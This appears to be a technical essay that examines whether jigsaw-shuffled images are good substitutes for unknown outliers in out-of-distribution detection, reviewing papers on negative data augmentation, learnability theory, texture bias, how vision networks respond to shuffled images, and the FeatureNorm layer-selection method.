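The claim that semantic shift is the hardest to detect goes back to one experiment, in which Hsu and colleagues tested four detectors with one network on DomainNet images. They wrote that semantic shift "turns out to be the hardest one to detect". Yu and colleagues cite that paper when they write that semantically shifted images are "known to be the hardest OOD to detect". In *EOOD*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) also use jigsaws to choose a layer. They write that jigsaws are "a challenging type of OOD to detect" because they keep some features of the training images but show a semantic shift.

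The latest wording is milder, but it describes different images. The sentence in *EOOD* is about jigsaws, while Hsu and colleagues tested intact photographs of unseen classes and no jigsaws.

Two qualifications also disappeared. The first is the word "only" in Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that data with "only semantic shift" is harder to detect, which matters because shuffling changes more than the content. The second is in Yu and colleagues' paper, which first argues that jigsaws "can be considered" semantically shifted, then later in the same section simply calls them semantically shifted.

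The claim may still be true. Researchers often compress an earlier result into a clause when they introduce a method. The argument could also start from a weaker premise that the controlled tests support, which is that new classes resembling the known ones are often hard to detect.

### What class is a shuffled dog?

The definition of semantic shift depends on labels, so a photograph of a horse clearly qualifies when the classifier knows only cats and dogs. A shuffled picture of a dog is harder to place because it is no longer a proper example of "dog" but doesn't show a new kind of object either. Someone could also call it a badly damaged picture of a dog, which would make the shift non-semantic.

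Defenders of the method can answer that the definition only requires a label outside the training set, not one that names a real kind of thing. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) take this approach in their theoretical paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, putting all outliers into one extra class, numbered $K+1$ after the $K$ known ones. A shuffled image of a dog fits in that class unless the dog was small enough to stay whole inside one tile.

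I think this answer rescues the label but weakens the next step.

The extra class also includes random noise, so "semantic shift" now covers horses, jigsaw-shuffled images and noise. The evidence that semantic shift is hard to detect comes from photographs of real but unseen classes. A horse is hard to tell from a dog because it has similar parts in similar places. Shuffling an image keeps the parts but moves them around, so the shared label is no reason to expect shuffled images to be as hard to detect as horses.

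### Seams as a second shift

The seams and broken outlines in a jigsaw change the image's appearance, and in the DomainNet ordering, inputs with both kinds of shift were the easiest to detect. The experiment behind the argument therefore suggests that jigsaws are easy to detect.

The best reply is that shuffling may add only a small change in appearance. A jigsaw leaves the inside of every tile unchanged, whereas a sketch replaces colour and texture across the whole picture. On a 3 by 3 grid, only about 3.5% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image touch a border between tiles. This reply is weaker for small images. At 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, the share is about 23%, so a small filter sliding over the image covers a possible seam at almost a quarter of its positions. Later layers combine information from wider areas, so seams can affect more of their output.

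### Do hard cases cover easy ones?

For a single, finished detector, the last step is true by definition. If it accepts 40% of jigsaws at some threshold and real outliers are easier for it, it accepts at most 40% of those too. But developers use jigsaws to choose between detectors or settings, and an outlier that is easy for one setting can be hard for another. Write $J$ for the jigsaws, $B$ for the real outliers and $s$ for the chosen setting. The guarantee requires

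$$\mathrm{FPR}_s(B) \le \mathrm{FPR}_s(J)$$

for that particular $s$, and a developer without real outliers can't check it.

The DomainNet experiment itself provides a counterexample. A developer choosing among its four detectors by AUROC on the hardest set, photographs of new classes, would pick maximum softmax probability, but ODIN and DeConf-C* did better on every other set. The ImageNet test in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) allows for such gaps by combining images of new classes, each checked for known objects, with synthetic "OOD unit-tests" meant to expose a detector's particular weaknesses.

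A substitute can also be hard for a reason that real outliers don't share. A jigsaw has familiar parts in the wrong arrangement, whereas a real outlier, such as a photograph of a horse, can have its parts in a natural arrangement. A detector that checks whether the parts are in plausible places could reject every jigsaw and accept the horse.

One result from Yu and colleagues fits this worry. They describe Places365, a collection of scene photographs, as semantically shifted from CIFAR-10 and similar to it in complexity, so a layer chosen with semantically shifted substitutes should work well on it. With a ResNet-18, their detector had an FPR95 of 62.5% on Places365, worse than the energy score's 43.7%, although it beat the energy score on four of the other five outlier sets. The choice of layer may not be the cause, since their score might do badly on Places365 at every layer.

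The best defence of the method is that jigsaws only have to produce roughly the same ranking of candidate settings as real outliers would, or at least put a good setting first. They don't have to resemble real outliers or be as hard to detect. Researchers can test the ranking on benchmarks, but a good result applies only to the outliers in the benchmark.

### Negatives close to the data

The strongest theoretical case for jigsaws, from *Negative Data Augmentation* (Sinha, Ayush and colleagues, 2021), does not require settling the dispute over semantic shift. The method adds altered training images that a model should treat as invalid, whereas ordinary data augmentation adds ones it should treat as valid, such as mirrored photographs.

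Sinha and colleagues argue that useful negatives lie just outside the support of the data, the set of images the data distribution can produce. Random noise is also outside the support, but a network learns little from rejecting it because it differs from photographs in so many ways. Convolutional networks handle local features well but not necessarily global ones, so they chose alterations that keep local features and break global ones. On this account, jigsaws are hard because they share textures and small parts with real photographs, whatever class they are assigned to.

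Sinha and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs) in their main experiments. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Sinha and colleagues gave the discriminator jigsaws as extra fakes. The fakes then come from the mixture $\lambda G + (1-\lambda)\bar{P}$, where $G$ is the distribution of generated images, $\bar{P}$ is the distribution of jigsaws, and $\lambda$ is the generator's share.

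Their Theorem 1 concerns the training objective

$$L_f(Q, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f^*(D(x))]$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of fakes, $D$ is the discriminator, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$ that determines how the objective measures the difference between two distributions. $f^*$ is its convex conjugate. If the supports of $p_{data}$ and $\bar{P}$ do not overlap, then for every $\lambda$ greater than 0 and up to 1,

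$$\arg\min_G \max_D L_f(G, D) = \arg\min_G \max_D L_f(\lambda G + (1-\lambda)\bar{P}, D) = p_{data}$$

With unlimited data and model capacity, adding jigsaws doesn't change the best generator, which still reproduces the real images exactly. In the proof, jigsaws have zero probability under $p_{data}$, so they add a fixed amount, $(1-\lambda)f(0)$, to the divergence between real images and fakes. The rest of the divergence is smallest when the generator matches the data.

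The best discriminator does change, because its output depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{data}(x)}{\lambda G(x) + (1-\lambda)\bar{P}(x)}$$

Once the generator matches the data, this ratio is $1/\lambda$ for real images and 0 for jigsaws, so the discriminator separates them. In an ordinary GAN at the same point, the ratio for a jigsaw is 0/0, and the objective leaves the discriminator's output undetermined. After training with jigsaws, the ratio is still 0/0 for any outlier that is neither a jigsaw nor a possible training image, so the theorem does not guarantee that the discriminator will detect horses or street numbers.

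The assumption that the supports don't overlap can also fail. A shuffled photograph of gravel may be just as plausible as the original. Suppose 10% of the training images are such textures, and shuffling turns each into another equally plausible one. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the value Sinha and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the generator's images make up 25% of all fakes and shuffled textures 7.5%. Even if the generator produced no textures, they would make up 23% of the fakes that could pass as real (7.5/32.5), compared with 10% of the real images. The best generator would therefore produce no textures.

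### What the jigsaw negatives achieved

Sinha and colleagues tested several alterations on CIFAR-10 with BigGAN, a standard GAN design. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a trained network. Lower scores are better, and BigGAN scored 18.64 without these alterations.

| Alteration | FID when treated as valid | FID when treated as negative |
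|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 98.09 | 12.61 |
| Cutout (one patch blanked) | 79.72 | 14.69 |
| Random crop | 20.02 | 15.05 |
| Gaussian | 44.41 | 18.72 |
| Random horizontal flip | 16.65 | 124.32 |

The flip result shows that the support assumption matters a great deal. A mirrored photograph is still plausible, so treating it as a fake ruined the generator. Using the Gaussian alteration, presumably added noise, as a negative made almost no difference, which fits the idea that networks learn little from obvious fakes.

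Random cropping is harder to explain, because a cropped photograph normally still looks plausible. Developers often pad CIFAR-10 images before cropping them, which can leave an artificial border. If that happened here, the border was enough to produce more than half of the improvement that jigsaws did, and the seams between jigsaw pieces may also explain part of the jigsaw result.

The gains were smaller on other datasets. Jigsaw negatives lowered FID from 22.19 to 19.72 on CIFAR-100 and from 38.14 to 37.24 on the face dataset CelebA. A 2 by 2 grid worked best, so these results don't directly support the 3 by 3 grid that Yu and colleagues chose.

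Sinha and colleagues also compared the discriminator's output for each real image with its output for the shuffled version. Without jigsaw training, the differences centred close to zero, so the discriminator barely distinguished the two. This is good evidence that jigsaws can be hard for a network that has never trained on them. With jigsaw training, the differences centred on about 10 logits. Sinha and colleagues believe the discriminator learned to use global features, but it could also have learned to detect breaks along the image's two midlines, where every seam in a 2 by 2 grid lies.

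MoCo-v2, a method for learning image features without labels, showed a similar pattern. The standard version gave photographs and their jigsaws similar features, but training with jigsaws as negative examples moved those features far apart. A simple classifier using the new features was about half a percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The anomaly-detection test comes closest to addressing unknown outliers. Sinha and colleagues trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10 and used the discriminator's output as the OOD score. The AUROC results follow.

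| Outliers | Without jigsaws | With jigsaws |
|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 70% | 69% |
| SVHN (street numbers) | 75% | 61% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 35% | 58% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 40% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 63% | 64% |
| Average of the five | 57% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted CIFAR-10) | 56% | 63% |

The average rose because of Places365 and TinyImageNet, where the original discriminator had done worse than chance. On SVHN, jigsaw training lowered performance by 14 points. The gain was 1 point on CIFAR-100, which is the closest of these sets to a pure semantic shift and should have improved the most if jigsaws were good stand-ins for new classes.

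Negatives work better when the developer knows which mistake to prevent. Sinha and colleagues trained a GAN on pictures of six dots, and it generated pictures of two to eight. When they added pictures of four, five and seven dots as negatives, it generated pictures of six. A developer facing unknown outliers doesn't know which mistakes to prevent.

### What familiar images can't reveal

Jigsaws add no information about the real outliers, because developers make them entirely from training images. In learning theory, a method that uses jigsaws still counts as learning only from ID data, so the limits on such methods apply to it.

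Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee better-than-random performance without assumptions about which outliers matter. Intuitively, for any detector, someone could choose outliers that look just like the images it accepts.

Fang and colleagues asked which assumptions would be enough. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm $A$, given $n$ ID training examples $S$, satisfies

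$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

for every combination $D$ of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. $R_D$ is the expected loss on a mixture of the two, and $H$ is the set of rules the algorithm can choose from. With enough familiar examples, the algorithm must come close to the best rule in $H$, whichever outliers arrive.

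OOD detection generally isn't learnable if the same image can occur as both ID and OOD, because the better decision for that image depends on how common outliers are, which the training data doesn't reveal. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection isn't learnable, even when the ID and OOD distributions never overlap, if the set of rules has limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), includes, for any given input, a rule that rejects it, and includes rules that accept infinitely many inputs. Limited capacity normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough here. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the negative results to AUROC, so measuring detectors without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

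They also found a condition that is close to the claim that hard cases cover easy ones. For each ID distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best available both on familiar images and on every outlier distribution under consideration. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, OOD detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. Jigsaws can't create such a rule, and even if one exists, the developer still needs a reason to think that jigsaws will lead to it.

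Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then found ways around it. They showed that knowing ID and OOD data don't overlap is not enough for learnability, even when the number of training examples needed can depend on the distribution, with no limit fixed in advance. Their proof uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, because a finite sample can't reveal the exception. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers, no learning rule can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every such case. With 10% outliers, that bound is 9%, compared with a 10% error from accepting every input.

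Sinha and colleagues needed the non-overlap assumption for their generator, but it does not make unknown outliers detectable. If there is also a known gap, so that every outlier lies further than some known distance $\tau$ from all possible ID inputs, a detector can safely accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all ID inputs. When the ID data also fits within a region of known size, a limit on the required number of examples can be calculated in advance. For images that number could be enormous, and it grows as $\tau$ shrinks, so more examples are needed when outliers are as close to the data as a good jigsaw is meant to be.

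Fang and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for images. They find that detection is learnable when outliers differ clearly in both content and style, but that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere. These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. For jigsaws, the favourable property would be that detectors which reject familiar parts in the wrong places also reject the outliers met in use. The theorems don't settle whether this holds for photographs.

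## How image networks respond to shuffled images

A detector that relies on a classifier's confidence will accept a shuffled image of a dog if the classifier still labels it "dog" with its usual confidence, but will easily flag it if that confidence collapses. Most experiments with shuffled images report accuracy, the share of images that keep their original label, which can mislead here. If a network's confidence dropped from 99% to 60% on every image, it would keep all its labels, yet a detector with a threshold of 80% would flag every jigsaw.

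### Texture bias and classification by small patches

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognize objects by texture more than by shape, a preference known as texture bias. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images that pair the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, a ResNet-50 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks between 17.2% and 42.9%. These results challenged the older account that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole objects, which implies that a shuffled object should confuse them. The bias came more from the training data than from the architecture. After training on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles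 of random paintings, a ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how far a classifier can get with no layout at all. Their BagNet scores each small patch of the image separately and averages the results:

$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_c^{\top} f(x_i)$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the logit for class $c$, $x_i$ is one of $N$ overlapping patches, $f$ turns a patch into 2,048 features, and $w_c$ holds the weights for the class. The average doesn't depend on the order of the patches, so a picture of five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues report 92.9% for an ordinary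 ResNet-50. Some of the useful patches don't show the object. For example, BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

BagNet can't use the layout of an image, but other networks might. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on images that a texture-synthesis algorithm had scrambled while preserving local statistics. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked several parts of an image, separately and together, and found that parts more than 30 pixels apart interacted little in their effect on VGG-16's output. These interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, so layout probably matters more to later models than the VGG-16 results suggest.

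### What pooling and attention do with the layout

An ordinary ResNet also averages its final features over all positions before it classifies the image. This step, called global average pooling, discards where each feature was. But each feature responds to a much larger region than a BagNet patch, so the layout can affect it before the averaging. Shuffling therefore changes the output through features whose region crosses a tile border, while the other features contribute nearly the same as before.

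A vision transformer handles layout differently. It describes each of its patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, by a vector $z_i = E x_i + p_i$, where $E x_i$ encodes the content and the position embedding $p_i$ encodes the location. Attention then updates each patch with a weighted sum over all patches:

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top} k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_j$$

The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned projections of $z$, and $d$ is their length. This sum doesn't depend on the order of the patches either. Without $p_i$, moving whole patches around would leave the classification unchanged.

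Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested how much position embeddings matter in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*. Their transformers kept more accuracy on shuffled ImageNet photographs than comparable convolutional networks did. A transformer without position embeddings still classified reasonably well and was even less sensitive to shuffling than those with them. Accuracy peaked when the shuffling grid matched the model's 14 by 14 grid of patches, because the shuffle then moved patches without cutting any.

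On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the borders of a 3 by 3 jigsaw fall about 75 and 149 pixels from the edge and cut through 52 of the transformer's 196 patches. The other 144 keep their content and most of their neighbours, which gives the attention layers plenty of intact evidence for the original label.

### A coarse grid and a fine one

Suppose a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels shows a dog whose head measures 60 by 60 pixels and whose eye measures 12 by 12. If a part of width $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, and the grid has $n$ by $n$ tiles of side $t$, the chance that the part stays whole is

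$$\left(\frac{n(t-w+1)}{nt-w+1}\right)^2$$

for $w \le t$, and zero for larger parts. The table also includes a patch of 33 pixels, the size BagNet uses. For the 3 by 3 grid, the image is 225 pixels wide so that the tiles fit.

| Grid | Tile side | Head stays whole | 33-pixel patch stays whole | Eye stays whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 112 pixels | 41% | 69% | 90% |
| 3 by 3 | 75 pixels | 8% | 45% | 80% |
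| 4 by 4 | 56 pixels | 0% | 25% | 71% |
| 8 by 8 | 28 pixels | 0% | 0% | 41% |

Shuffling an image on a 2 by 2 grid often leaves the animal's head intact, and nearly always the eye. An 8 by 8 grid breaks up anything as large as a head, leaving only fur and a few small details.

Accuracy falls as shuffling breaks up the larger parts of an image. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested a ResNet-18 on shuffled photographs of everyday objects from the Caltech-256 dataset. Of the images it had classified correctly when intact, the network still classified 84.8% correctly on a 2 by 2 grid, 51.5% on a 4 by 4 grid and 10.8% on an 8 by 8 grid. An 8 by 8 grid leaves many details the size of an eye whole, so such details alone were evidently not enough for this network to recognize most of the images, although the extra seams may also have lowered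 its accuracy.

Resolution also seems to matter. On TinyImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels before enlargement, the figures for the same grids were 66.7%, 24.9% and 4.5%. Zhang and Zhu attribute the difference mainly to resolution, though the two datasets also contain different classes. They did not shuffle CIFAR-10 because its images were too small, yet OOD researchers make 3 by 3 jigsaws from images of that size. The same grid may therefore make a small image much harder for a network to recognise than a large one.

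The classifier's training also affects the result. Zhang and Zhu trained some networks on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. One of these, a ResNet-18, kept 58.1% of its correct answers on the 2 by 2 grid. An ordinary ResNet-18, deliberately undertrained to have similar accuracy on intact images, kept 75.6%.

### Transformers on hundreds of tiles

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used much finer grids in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*. They tested ViT-B/16, a standard transformer with 16-pixel patches, on images of 384 by 384 pixels. It classified 84.1% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. It still gave the original label, out of 1,000 classes, to 57.8% of images shuffled in 32-pixel tiles (a 12 by 12 grid). With 24-pixel tiles the figure was 32.9%, compared with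 9.2% for a similar convolutional network.

Qin and colleagues suggest that alignment explains part of the drop from 57.8% to 32.9%, because 24-pixel tiles, unlike 32-pixel tiles, cut through the transformer's patches. But the 24-pixel tiles are also smaller, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The paper shows example images that the transformer labelled with high confidence after shuffling, but gives no average confidence, so the examples may not be typical.

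They then trained a transformer only on shuffled images with the original labels. It classified 79.1% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, 5 points below the ordinary model, but scored 17 points below that model on artistic renditions of the same classes. The information that survives shuffling is therefore enough to classify familiar photographs but is unreliable when the style changes.

Their remedy, negative augmentation, discourages the network from relying on those surviving features. It adds a second term to the usual loss:

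$$L = L_{ce}(x) + \lambda L_{neg}(\tilde{x}), \qquad L_{neg}(\tilde{x}) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled version of $x$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. That term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. Training with this term, or with either of two alternatives that push apart the network's outputs or features for $x$ and $\tilde{x}$, brought accuracy on the altered images close to that of random guessing.

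The benefits elsewhere were small but fairly consistent. For a transformer that already used strong data augmentation, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 56.2% on corrupted ImageNet photographs and from 23.0% to 23.4% on artistic renditions. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.0%. These results show that a network can learn to respond differently to jigsaws and intact images, as Sinha and colleagues' discriminator did, and that ordinary training doesn't require it to. The tests concern known classes, so they don't show whether such a network would flag new ones.

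### Confidence on a 3 by 3 grid

The best evidence on confidence comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025). In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they compared people and networks on 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories, shuffled on 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 grids. For the networks, they added the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in a category, such as the dog breeds, and counted an answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on shuffled images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

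| Observer | 3 by 3 | 6 by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0% | 24.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9% | 64.7% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The figures for the basic ResNet-50 give a rough detection result. The model passed the 0.5 test on 95.4% of the originals, and 83.2% of that is 79.4%. A detector that accepted every image with a category probability above 0.5 would therefore accept at least 95% of the originals and at least 79% of the 3 by 3 jigsaws. Its FPR95 could be lower than 79%, because the threshold that accepts exactly 95% of the originals may be above 0.5. On the 6 by 6 grid, the minimum share of jigsaws accepted falls to 26%. For the CLIP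 model, the minimums are 90% on the 3 by 3 grid and 71% on the 6 by 6 grid.

Two features of the experiment make jigsaws look harder to flag than they might be in practice. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so the objects were probably clear before shuffling. Adding up the class probabilities within a category also hides confusion between its classes. A shuffled photograph of a terrier that gets 30% for each of two terrier breeds passes the test with 60%, but its maximum softmax probability is only 30%.

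A test on an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and labels it, also suggests that a network can stay confident after some rearrangement. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports that, in most categories, swapping patches inside the box three times left the label unchanged and the confidence similar. In one example, the detector labelled a shark as an aeroplane both before and after the swaps. However, three swaps disturb an object less than a full shuffle does.

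The human results create a different problem for the jigsaw argument, because people named nearly all the 3 by 3 jigsaws correctly after a brief glimpse. The shuffle had broken up the object without hiding its class. Such a jigsaw can be hard to flag for the same reason as the mildly corrupted photographs in the earlier experiments. It still contains what matters for classification, which makes it a doubtful stand-in for a new class.

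Burgert and colleagues also dispute the texture-bias account. They argue that the images used by Geirhos and colleagues contained pieces of shape as well as texture, and that the texture covered the background as well as the object. In their own test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, compared with 27.6% on the shuffled 6 by 6 grid. They conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear.

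However, the comparison may exaggerate the importance of shape, because the two treatments were not equally strong. By the study's own measures, 6 by 6 shuffling left only 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about 52% of the texture. The dispute matters little for coarse jigsaws, because large tiles preserve both texture and local shape. It matters more for fine grids, where a network that relied on texture alone should have kept more of its accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 did.

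### CLIP and the traces of image generators

CLIP's good results don't extend to very small tiles. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, tested a larger version, ViT-L/14, on 2,000 photographs from Caltech101, another collection of everyday objects. The model chose among 102 text labels without training on that collection. Accuracy was 89.7% on intact images, 78.6% with 64-pixel tiles, 61.4% with 32-pixel tiles and 33.9% with 16-pixel tiles. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, so the smallest tiles formed a 14 by 14 grid. None of these tile sizes is a multiple of the model's 14-pixel patch size, so part of the loss may come from tile edges that fall inside patches.

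Lee and colleagues also trained CLIP to tell eight districts of Los Angeles apart in street photographs. Shuffling 64-pixel tiles changed 5.3% of its answers before this training and 17.2% after they retrained the whole image encoder. Accuracy on intact photographs rose from 39.0% to 82.1%. A model can evidently become more sensitive to layout when layout helps with its task, so results for general-purpose CLIP may not carry over to a version adapted for a particular job.

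Researchers who detect AI-generated images use shuffling for almost the opposite purpose to jigsaw OOD detection. They want to weaken an image's content while keeping the small traces that its generator left. *When Semantics Regulate* (Chu, You et al., 2025) found that CLIP-based detectors tend to learn what the generated training images depict, and then fail on images from other generators. Shuffling the training images reduced this problem. In the paper's full method, which leaves CLIP's deepest layers unchanged, shuffling raised average accuracy across eight generators from 81.7% to 90.1%. Four other detectors did worse or failed to learn when trained on shuffled images.

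Chu and colleagues also plotted CLIP's features in two dimensions. Intact images clustered by content, and shuffling largely broke up these clusters. This suggests that a detector that compares an image's features with those of known classes might flag finely shuffled images even when the tiles keep useful detail. But the study used tiles of 8 to 32 pixels, far smaller than those of a 3 by 3 jigsaw, and it measured how well the system identified generated images, not whether CLIP still recognised the objects in them.

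Its results on tile size are also hard to interpret. The smaller of two CLIP models scored highest with 14-pixel tiles (85.7%), but fell to 77.7% with 16-pixel tiles and rose to 84.0% with 32-pixel tiles. Chu and colleagues explain that very small tiles leave too much content and large ones destroy fine traces. This seems backwards, since smaller tiles break up more of the picture. *SFLD* (2025), an earlier CLIP-based method that combines scores from shuffled and intact images, worked best with tiles of 28 and 56 pixels.

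An image cut into small tiles and shuffled can keep enough local detail for a network to classify it. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes ResNet-50 networks trained and tested on shuffled images to identify which generator had produced each one. They were right 99.4% of the time with 32-pixel tiles and 92.5% with 8-pixel tiles. Because the networks were trained on shuffled images, these results show how much information the tiles hold, but not how a network trained on intact photographs would respond to shuffled ones.

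None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments reports an AUROC or FPR95 for jigsaws against intact photographs, so they don't directly measure how hard jigsaws are for current models to flag. The closest evidence is the 0.5 threshold used by Burgert and colleagues, which suggests that 3 by 3 jigsaws of large, clear photographs remain hard for confidence-based detectors to flag. Finer grids are probably easier, since even CLIP loses much of its accuracy on them, but Lee and colleagues didn't record the confidence values needed to confirm this. Scores computed from a network's internal features, such as the feature norm, could respond differently.

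## Choosing a network layer with shuffled images

A detector that uses a network's internal features must take them from a particular depth, and the best one isn't obvious in advance. After training, Yu and colleagues compare how strongly each block of the network responds to training images and to jigsaw-shuffled copies of them. The detector then uses the block with the largest relative difference and doesn't use the jigsaws again.

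### FeatureNorm and NormRatio

Their OOD score is called FeatureNorm. A block's feature map has $M$ channels, each a grid of numbers recording where in the image one learned filter responded. For channel $m$, with values $z_m(w,h)$, the norm is

$$a_m = \sqrt{\sum_{w,h} \max(z_m(w,h),\,0)^2}$$

The maximum turns negative values into zero, because Yu and colleagues treat a negative response as a filter that is switched off. A channel with the four values 3, −5, 4 and 0 therefore has a norm of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. FeatureNorm is the average over the block's channels:

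$$F(x;B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m$$

If the block's only other channel has a norm of 1, the block's FeatureNorm is 3. A high FeatureNorm is taken as a sign that the image is familiar, because training tunes the filters to the known classes, so other images should activate them less. However, FeatureNorm ignores negative values. In *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park (2023) argues that an ordinary feature norm misses how far neurons are switched off, which can make a detector mistake familiar images for unknown ones. Park proposes a norm that measures both activation and deactivation.

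NormRatio is the measure that picks the block. For training images $x_i$ and their 3 by 3 jigsaws $\hat{x}_i$,

$$R_B = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{F(x_i;B)}{F(\hat{x}_i;B)}$$

Suppose every training image has a FeatureNorm of 2.0 at block A and 3.0 at block B, and every jigsaw has 1.0 at A and 2.5 at B. The ratio of training norm to jigsaw norm is 2.0 at A and 1.2 at B, so the method chooses A. If real outliers have a norm of 2.1 at A and 2.0 at B, the detector accepts all of them because 2.1 is above the training images' 2.0. Block B would have rejected them, since their norm there is well below the training images' 3.0.

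The ratio can also be a poor measure of how well a block separates the jigsaws themselves from the originals, because it ignores how much the norms vary from image to image. If the originals' norms are spread evenly between 1 and 10 and each jigsaw has exactly half the norm of its original, NormRatio is 2, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the originals sits at 1.45, and 79% of the jigsaws are above it. A block where every original has a norm of 1.2 and every jigsaw has a norm of 1.0 separates them perfectly, with a ratio of only 1.2.

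### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yu and colleagues tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10 against six outlier sets, and three trained on ImageNet against four. The table shows FPR95 in per cent for FeatureNorm and the energy score, first averaged over all the outlier sets, then for the Places scene photographs alone.

| Network | Block chosen | FeatureNorm, average | Energy, average | FeatureNorm, Places | Energy, Places |
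|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 7 of 8 | 25.7 | 29.7 | 62.5 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | 11 of 12 | 13.5 | 28.7 | 48.7 | 39.1 |
| VGG11 (CIFAR-10) | 6 of 8 | 39.3 | 46.5 | 65.3 | 51.7 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 15 of 16 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 64.9 |
| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 13 of 13 | 27.6 | 53.5 | 41.8 | 66.3 |
| MobileNetV3 (ImageNet) | 17 of 17 | 35.6 | 61.6 | 58.5 | 69.4 |

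The best CIFAR-10 result is on WideResNet-28, where FeatureNorm cuts the average FPR95 by more than half. Much of the reduction comes from SVHN's street numbers (3.8%, against 33.1% for the energy score) and close-ups of textures (14.2% against 46.1%). Neither dataset represents ordinary photographs of a new kind of object well.

Places365, which Yu and colleagues class as semantically shifted, is closer to that. FeatureNorm does worse than energy there on all three CIFAR-10 networks, not only on ResNet18. On WideResNet-28, it does worse only by the threshold-based measure, and its AUROC is higher, at 90.9% against 88.5% for energy. On the other two networks, it does worse by both measures.

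The ImageNet results show that FeatureNorm doesn't always fail on scenes. Yu and colleagues also call SUN (another collection of scenes) and Places semantically shifted from ImageNet, and on VGG16 FeatureNorm does much better than energy on both. On SUN, its FPR95 is 28.1%, compared with 59.3% for energy.

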